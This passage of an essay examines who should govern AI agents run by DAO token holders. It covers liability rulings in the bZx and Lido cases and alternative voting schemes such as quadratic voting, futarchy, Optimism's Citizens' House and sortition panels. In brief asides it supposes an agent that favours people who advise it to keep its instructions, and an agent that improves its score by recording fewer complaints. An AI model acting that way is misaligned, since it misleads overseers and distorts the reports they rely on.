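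A stronger answer is that users might govern worse. They could bankrupt the agent within a year by voting to make the service free. That is a good reason not to give users all the votes, but it doesn't justify giving them no protection.

### Four agents

How far these arguments reach depends mostly on who bears the consequences of what the agent does.

Token holders' right to decide is easiest to defend when the agent makes art, as Botto does. A collector who dislikes the chosen picture doesn't bid, and everyone else can ignore it. If the holders have real rights over the agent, ownership is enough to justify their choosing its pictures by any rule they like, including one that favours the rich. Ownership is no longer enough if the agent starts making degrading images of real people, because those people have an interest in its instructions even if they own no tokens.

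When an agent trades only its holders' money, the two meanings of "stake" nearly coincide. A 10% loss costs each holder in proportion to their tokens, so voting by tokens is close to voting by financial interest. It is further from voting by interests in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's wider sense, because the same $10,000 may be one person's savings and a negligible amount for an investment fund. A majority can also vote for risks that the minority never wanted. Letting holders withdraw their share of the money before such a change took effect would protect them properly. Ownership would not give holders the right to approve trades that manipulated the market at other people's expense.

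The arguments fail for an agent that screens applicants for loans or jobs. Suppose the holders save $50,000 a year by ending human review of its rejections, and as a result 20 people are wrongly rejected for jobs that would have paid each of them $10,000 more than their next best option. Together they lose $200,000. They own no tokens, they didn't choose the agent, and they may not know that an agent read their applications. If many employers use the same agent, applicants can't avoid it by applying elsewhere.

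Applicants need not have a vote on their own applications, since each would vote to be accepted. They can reasonably ask for protections closer to Goodin's limits on scope: a ban on irrelevant grounds for rejection, an explanation, and a way to appeal. Token holders could still vote on the agent's budget or its choice of model, as long as those votes couldn't remove the protections.

An agent that runs shared infrastructure, such as a payment network, affects its users and subjects them to its rules. Users can't easily leave because the people they want to pay are on the same network. Even a justified decision can hurt them, as the halt of the Cosmos Hub blockchain did. Token holders also have a large interest in the network, which gives them a claim to some of the control, but none of the four arguments justifies giving them all of it.

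### Companies already steer AI for their owners

The strongest reply for token holders is that companies own the leading AI models. Users don't vote on a chatbot's instructions, and applicants don't vote on a bank's scoring software. If it is acceptable for owners to control those systems, it is hard to see why token holders shouldn't control an agent. Token voting may even be better, because it is public and open to anyone with a little money.

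One response is to accept the comparison with shareholder voting and criticise both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey name the capitalist firm, along with the patriarchal family and some religious groups, among the main cases in which private associations give people too little power over decisions that affect them. They also cite shareholder votes as an example of proportionality. The two positions are compatible because votes by shareholding can divide power fairly among investors but unfairly between investors and workers. The same distinction applies to token holders and users.

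The other response is that law makes company control tolerable. A bank's owners may instruct its software as they please, but only within laws on matters such as discrimination, fraud and privacy. In a democracy, applicants help elect the people who write those laws, so they have an indirect say in what the bank may do. If the bank breaks the law, a court can identify who is responsible and locate the bank's money.

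This answers only part of the comparison, because the same laws generally apply to people who act through a DAO. However, the laws are not equally easy to enforce in both cases. In 2021, bZx's founders transferred the lending service to its token holders. On a public call before the transfer, co-founder Kyle Kistner said the aim was to be unable to comply when regulators asked, "because we've given it all to the community". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California quoted the remark in its ruling, along with a U.S. regulator's conclusion that the founders had expected the change to protect the service from oversight.

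A token vote inside a registered company that operates where its users live has about as good a claim to legitimacy as a shareholder vote. If the same vote instructs an agent whose owners are anonymous and whose servers nobody can find, the users lose the legal protection that made control by owners acceptable. Even for a company's users, the law offers incomplete protection. Legislators may not have caught up with what agents can do, and an agent with users in fifty countries affects many people who had no part in electing the legislators who regulate it.

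### Holders as partners in the harm

If token holders claim the right to direct an agent, they should presumably answer for what it does. Courts in California have begun to consider when members of a DAO are responsible for one another's conduct. None of the cases below concerned an AI agent, so applying them to agents is an inference.

The bZx case began in November 2021, when a developer opened a document attached to a fraudulent email. The document gave a thief the key to funds on two of the three blockchains the service used, and users lost about $55 million. Nineteen of them, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued for negligence. By then the DAO had approved its own compensation plan, but the complaint alleged that full repayment under it would take thousands of years. Token holders had decided how much the victims would get and when, and victims without tokens had no vote.

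In March 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the claim proceed against Kistner and two investment firms, and dismissed it against some other defendants. Its reasoning had three main steps:

1. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to.
2. The complaint plausibly described such a business, because holders of the BZRX token could propose and vote on decisions and could vote to share out the treasury.
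3. Anyone holding a BZRX token was therefore a partner, and partners can be liable for the whole of the partnership's debts.

The court was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, and at that stage it had to assume the allegations were true. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible*, the court made no finding of liability, but its reasoning would apply even to passive holders who never vote.

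That would be harsh on small holders. A member of Mara's group with 1,000 tokens could in principle owe everything the agent's victims lost. A large holder with an anonymous address might pay nothing, because victims can collect only from partners they can find.

According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx DAO, after nobody answered its lawsuit. The court accepted that the regulator had adequately described Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which can be sued even though it never registered as a company.

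*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024) involved a narrower theory of which token holders are partners. Lido is a DAO that pools customers' ether, uses it to help confirm Ethereum transactions and keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens, sold them at a loss, and sued over Lido's failure to register them as securities. He argued that only holders who could take a meaningful part in running the business were partners. The federal judge let the claims proceed against three large investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. According to the complaint, Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for Lido to sell it more. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

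This ruling also came before any trial, and Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a partnership of the founders alone or of every holder. But the narrower theory fits the argument for token voting better, because it ties responsibility to the power to affect decisions. It would hold whales and active delegates responsible, but not the member with 1,000 tokens.

The ruling could also discourage people from taking part. DL News reports that Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said that even posting in a forum might now make a member liable. His firm was a defendant, and another commentator, Van der Heyden, called such reactions "overblown". The ruling relied on much more than forum posts, including purchases of $25 million and $70 million. Even so, small holders who already have little reason to vote may stay out while it is unclear what makes a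 member liable.

Lido's defenders tried two arguments that the makers of an AI agent might also use. A company called Dolphin told the court that Lido was only software, which anyone could copy, and that its votes were just "polls". Chhabria replied that Samuels was suing the people who ran one particular copy, with a treasury and more than 70 employees. A proposal to Lido's token holders, published on Goverland, included the second argument, that the supposed partners didn't know each other's identities.

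A project that advertises control by token holders would undermine that claim if it argued in its defence that the votes are only polls, because the holders would then not steer the agent and premise 6 would fail. Binding votes, however, would give the holders the kind of control that made the investors in Lido possible partners.

Liability could make holders consider the people they harm. If the users in the opening example could recover the full $1,000,000, each holder would owe $1,000 for a gain of $100, and the holders would vote No. But voting Yes would still profit them on average if the chance of having to pay was below 10%. Few users would sue alone over $1, so the deterrent depends on users suing as a group and finding holders who can pay.

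The users would also need a legal claim. In California, people who negligently cause purely financial losses usually owe nothing unless they have a special relationship with the victim. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found such a relationship in the bZx case partly because the victims were bZx's customers, earlier thefts had made the danger foreseeable, and the service had promised them safety. Someone who lost money because of an agent but had never used it or been promised safety might find a special relationship harder to show.

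*What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, 2026) gives DAOs a lawyer's advice to set up a recognised legal entity, since members without one still risk their own money. Victims of a harmful instruction would then have a named defendant, but they could normally collect only what the entity owned, and the holders who had voted for the instruction could keep the rest of their money.

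## Other ways to assign the votes

Stake caps, secret ballots and token locks all leave token holders in charge. A group can also separate votes from tokens, wholly or partly. Each method fixes some failures of token voting but adds its own weakness.

| Rule | Who decides | What it repairs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | Token holders, by the square root of their tokens | Whales who outvote everyone | A reward for splitting tokens among accounts |
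| One person, one vote | Every verified person | Rule by wealth | Fake or rented identities |
| Reputation | Members with a record of useful work | Votes for sale on an exchange | Power for whoever awards the reputation |
| Two chambers | Token holders and affected people, separately | Costs that holders impose on outsiders | Deadlock, or a second chamber that rarely acts |
| Futarchy | Traders who bet on a proposal's effects | Uninformed voters | Dependence on one measure of success |
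| Public panels | A sample of the people affected | Exclusion and low turnout | Power for whoever sets the questions |

### Square roots and split accounts

Quadratic voting, as DAOs usually apply it, gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. In Mara's group, the software company's owner would have about 707 votes for 500,000 tokens, and a member with 1,000 tokens would have about 32. The owner would have about 22 times as many votes as the member, instead of 500 times as many.

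But splitting a holding evenly over *n* accounts multiplies its votes by √*n*. A holder with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes by keeping them in one account, or 1,000 by splitting them over 100 accounts. The company's owner could restore the 500-to-1 advantage with 500 accounts. The rule therefore needs proof of identity, and even that wouldn't stop the owner from lending tokens to 499 real people who agreed to vote as told.

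Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023), in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?*, took the square root of the tokens behind each validator on ten blockchains. The Gini coefficient improved by 37% on average. The number of validators needed to block new entries roughly doubled, and the number needed to approve them rose by 80%. These results are closer to a best case than a forecast, because they were calculated from existing holdings, which validators had built up under a rule that gave them no extra weight for splitting.

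Economists designed quadratic voting to let people express how much they care about a question. Each voter gets a budget of credits to spend across many questions. One vote on a question costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine, so each extra vote costs two credits more than the last. Someone who cares twice as much about a question will keep buying until the next vote costs about twice as much, and will end up with about twice as many votes. If budgets are equal, voting power is then roughly proportional to people's interests, which is the principle Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend. Taking the square root of a token balance does not have this effect, because the holder spends nothing and has the same number of votes on every question.

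### Proving that each voter is one person

One person, one vote removes the advantage of wealth, but the group must know that each account belongs to a different person. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish this without a government register. World scans people's irises, and Passport collects evidence from several accounts that are hard to fake. Idena, a blockchain, had all its users solve puzzles at the same time, much like the test in Douceur's paper.

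No one could take Idena's test for two accounts at the same time. But *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how organisers paid other people to take it and kept control of their accounts. Idena could therefore count people correctly while a few organisers controlled many votes.

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, let individual users become voting citizens if they had been active enough on its networks and passed an identity check with a valid Passport or World ID (Cuesta Cañada, 2025, *Governance in Season 8*). The activity requirement makes fake citizens harder to create, but it also shuts out occasional users, and it would shut out a job applicant who met an AI agent only once.

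### Reputation and the people who award it

A group can instead give votes to people who have done useful work and forbid them from selling those votes. DAOstack, a platform for running DAOs, did this from 2019 until its last group left in 2023. Members received voting power, called reputation, when a DAO was founded or when a proposal granted it to them.

*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) found from the platform's records that control still became concentrated in the larger groups. In dxDAO, the most active group, 16 of the 489 members held more than half of the reputation, and the Gini coefficient was 0.90. Control was less concentrated in Genesis Alpha, where a majority required 62 of the 268 members and the coefficient was 0.38.

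The ban on selling reputation stops a rich outsider from buying votes, but it does little against insiders. If members vote by reputation on who gets more reputation, those who already have the most also have the most say over newcomers. An AI agent that awards reputation may also be biased. If Mara's grant agent awarded it for helpful advice, the agent could favour the people who advised it to keep its current instructions.

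Assigning votes by an independent record of who was right would be safer. Members could then earn votes for correct warnings, such as that an applicant was a fraud. But accuracy is no reason to prefer one member's priorities to another's, because a preference for funding manuals over new features can't be proved correct.

### Probation for robots

Robots are convenient for testing earned votes because the experimenter knows which ones are honest. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that roamed a floor and estimated what share of its tiles were white. The true share was 25%. Some malicious robots always reported zero, and others reported slightly less than the swarm's average to avoid standing out.

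The robots could vote on expulsions about every eight minutes. Each eligible robot submitted a list of suspects, and a smart contract removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it. All lists counted equally, but newcomers had to contribute valid estimates before they could vote. The researchers compared requiring one estimate with requiring ten.

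In the hardest test, malicious robots kept joining a swarm of 12 honest ones, and two more arrived for every robot expelled. Under the short probation, the newcomers voted out honest robots and at the worst point made up the whole swarm. Under the long probation, they reached 80% of the swarm, but their share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers stopped adding them. The researchers ran each setting ten times in simulation and once with physical robots, and the results were broadly similar. The swarm also expelled honest robots by mistake, particularly when the malicious ones were subtle.

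Zakir and colleagues describe the rule they tested as reputation-based, because newcomers earned the vote through their work. They also discuss token-weighted and quadratic voting, and warn that a few robots could accumulate most of the tokens and then behave maliciously. They tested neither rule, so their experiments can't show how much damage token-rich robots would do.

The study does support a waiting period before newcomers vote. It is less clear whether the period would stop a patient attacker like Synthetify's, who spent two months making sure that nobody was watching. Honest robots in the study judged only recent estimates, and none of the malicious robots behaved well for a long time before misbehaving.

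### Optimism's second chamber

Optimism gave token holders and other affected people separate chambers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, votes in the Token House depend on how many OP tokens a person owns, while each member of the Citizens' House has one vote. Cuesta Cañada says the aim was to reduce the risk of a platform changing against the interests of people who depend on it.

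From 2025, the Citizens' House had three groups: up to 1,000 individual users, the busiest applications, and the blockchains that shared revenue with Optimism. Many proposals passed automatically unless one of these groups or the token holders vetoed them. Each group needed fewer objections for a veto when more groups objected. Voters didn't have to read every proposal, but not objecting counted as consent.

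According to the voting record kept by Agora, opposition among the chamber's members ranged from 0.3% to 3.57% on six proposals that both houses could veto, well below the 17% needed for a veto. All six were software upgrades that members may have had no reason to stop, so the record doesn't show that the chamber was useless. But it also contains no case in which the chamber protected anyone.

In 2026, the Optimism Foundation, which supports the network, paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* cites low and falling participation, and suggests that members may have faced less risk because the network's business customers could now host their own systems or choose which upgrades to adopt. That explanation is reasonable for companies, but it applies less well to ordinary users, who cannot host a blockchain.

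Token holders later voted on a proposal to move 546.9 million OP tokens, reserved for giveaways to users, into a fund that the Foundation would use for business partnerships and other incentives. It passed by 17.97 million votes to 10.93 million. The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote* reports that 8.486 million of the votes in favour came from Test in Prod, a development team that says the Optimism Collective provides all its funding. Without those votes, the proposal would have lost by about 9.5 million to 10.9 million.

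The Foundation acknowledged that the sharpest criticism was about accountability. Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* promises annual reports on total spending but keeps the terms of individual deals private. Users had no chamber of their own by the time token holders redirected the tokens meant for them. The partnerships may still benefit users, and citizens might not have vetoed the change even if allowed to.

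Optimism was also a weak test of shared power. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the Foundation even to create proposals. In the forum thread under Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup #39b*, a member objected that "a veto isn't shared power" and that citizens could only react to the Token House's decisions.

A second chamber also did not ensure that money went to the right projects. Citizens helped divide Optimism's retroactive grants, which reward useful work after it is done. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2026) finds significant shortcomings in how the system allocated more than $100 million. Its criticism is of the allocation rules, though, so a different electorate using the same rules might have done no better.

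### Betting on the result of a decision

Futarchy asks traders to forecast what a proposal would do, and lets the forecast decide. MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, runs such markets for itself and other groups. If Mara's group used one to decide on the higher spending cap, it would work roughly like this:

1. The group chooses a measure of success, usually the price of its own token.
2. The proposal opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the token.
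3. People trade in either market. Someone who expects the higher cap to make the token more valuable buys in the pass market.
4. After a few days, the system compares the average prices. If the token trades at $1.05 in the pass market and $1.00 in the fail market, the cap goes up.
5. The system cancels all trades in the fail market and returns the money, because the group did not reject the proposal. Trades in the pass market stand.

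Unlike voting, a market rewards people for studying proposals. A small holder's vote almost never changes a result, but a trader who knows something others don't can profit from it at once, and careless traders lose money to careful ones. Strnad cites work showing that markets can approximate a vote weighted ideally by competence, but only under restrictive assumptions about what traders want.

Futarchy can also make a harmful proposal expensive to pass. The software company's owner wanted an instruction that would bring in $300,000 a year and cut the token's price from $1 to $0.80. To get it passed, the owner would have to keep the pass price above $1 by buying from traders who expected the token to be worth less. If others sold two million tokens at that price, the owner would lose $400,000 on them, plus $100,000 on the 500,000 tokens already held. If others sold only 200,000, the total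 loss would be $140,000, and the owner would recover it within a year. The protection therefore depends on having enough traders with enough money, which a small DAO may not attract.

At least a dozen teams had used MetaDAO when Blockworks published *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* describes the last quarter of 2025 as MetaDAO's first with operating income, on fees of $2.51 million. Revenue then fell by almost 80%, to $556,000, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. These figures measure how much people traded, not whether the markets chose better than voters would have. Testing that would require comparing similar decisions made both ways.

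Someone still has to carry out a market's decision. In June 2026, MetaDAO's markets approved an offer to buy out holders of a token called ZKFG, but nobody executed it, and the buyout took three attempts, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*. Blockworks reports that any three of six keyholders can also remove or cancel a proposal.

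DAOstack used bets less ambitiously, to predict whether members would approve a proposal. A proposal that attracted enough favourable bets could pass with a majority of the votes cast, instead of half of all voting weight. Of the proposals that got this boost, 97% passed, but that is weak evidence of accurate forecasting because the boost itself made passing easier. The design relied on independent forecasters, but few took part, and richer members could in effect pay for a faster vote. Davó et al. found that 83% of bets came from members betting on their own DAO's proposals, and that nearly a third of proposals had a bet from their own author.

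A group that uses markets must still choose a goal. If the measure is the token's price, futarchy would approve the change that brought 1,000 holders $100 each and cost a million users $1 each, unless traders expected enough users to leave. The group could measure upheld complaints or repaired security flaws instead, but somebody has to pick the measure, define it and collect the data. Strnad warns that a handful of people might settle these details, even if a routine vote approves them. An agent that reported the complaints against it could also improve its score by recording fewer of them.

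### Asking people who own no tokens

AI companies have experimented with public input that involves no tokens. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which drew principles for a model from about 1,000 American adults. About half of these principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

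That model was an experiment, but the exercise had a small effect on a product. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the principles for its Claude 3 models. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world compared possible answers to sensitive questions. They mostly agreed with the company's written rules for its models. Where they disagreed, OpenAI revised some rules and declined to change others. A revised rule is only indirect evidence that a model's behaviour changed, and in both cases the company decided which of the public's views to adopt.

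An assembly drawn by lot could have more authority. Organisers pay its members for their time and let them question experts before they decide. The assembly can be small. If 60% of an agent's users oppose the sale of their messages, an assembly of 100 has about a 97% chance of containing a majority against it. Each member also has much more reason to study the question, with one vote in 100 rather than one in a million.

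Someone who wants to buy a small panel's decision needs only 51 people, although late selection and short terms would leave little time to find them. The organisers draw members from a list, and a person with ten accounts on it has ten chances of selection. The organisers also choose the experts and the wording of the question. A panel asked how an agent should explain its rejections may never get to discuss whether it should reject people at all.

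### Budgets for holders, limits for the people affected

Token holders and outsiders can vote on different decisions. Optimism's *Citizens House* concludes from its experiments that different decisions need different voters. Zakir and colleagues suggest a similar division for robots, in which people would vote on the rules and robots would make routine decisions within them.

Token holders could decide how much Mara's grant agent spends and how much computing time it uses. They pay for both, and votes on amounts are less prone to cycles than votes on goals. A panel drawn by lot from grant applicants and users of the software would set limits on the agent's conduct. The panel might forbid favours to companies that token holders own, and require the agent to give reasons for each rejection and allow appeals to a human reviewer. Holders could not relax those limits, and the panel could not raise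 the budget. Both groups would have to agree to move a decision from one to the other.

The evidence supports parts of this arrangement, but none of the projects described here has governed an AI agent in this way. Ordinary people can write principles that influence a model, and holders have a reasonable claim to direct their own money. Optimism's record suggests that it is better to pay a small panel to decide than to wait for thousands of people to object, and that no foundation should be able to suspend the panel.

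Money and conduct are also hard to separate. Holders who disliked the right of appeal could leave it in place and stop paying the reviewers. The panel could prevent this by requiring a minimum budget for appeals, but it would then be spending the holders' money. The panel could also shut the agent down without voting to do so, by banning every model that made occasional mistakes.

Deadlock is another danger. If the agent finds a harmful loophole in the limits, holders cannot close it alone, and the panel may not be in session. Letting either side suspend the agent would help in an emergency, but each could then threaten suspension to win concessions on matters the other controls.

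Token holders can object that they took the financial risk and that outsiders should not reduce the value of what they bought. The objection has some force if the panel can add any restriction it likes after people have invested. It is much weaker against limits that protect things the holders never owned, such as users' messages and the fair treatment of applicants. Publishing the limits before selling tokens would also let buyers factor them into the price they pay.

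Under this arrangement, whoever runs the server could still ignore a rule about fair treatment. To enforce the rule, the panel would need its own access to the agent's records and the power to suspend the agent's permissions. The holders and operators who now have those powers would gain little by giving them up. The Optimism Foundation did give users a chamber, but later paused it on its own authority.
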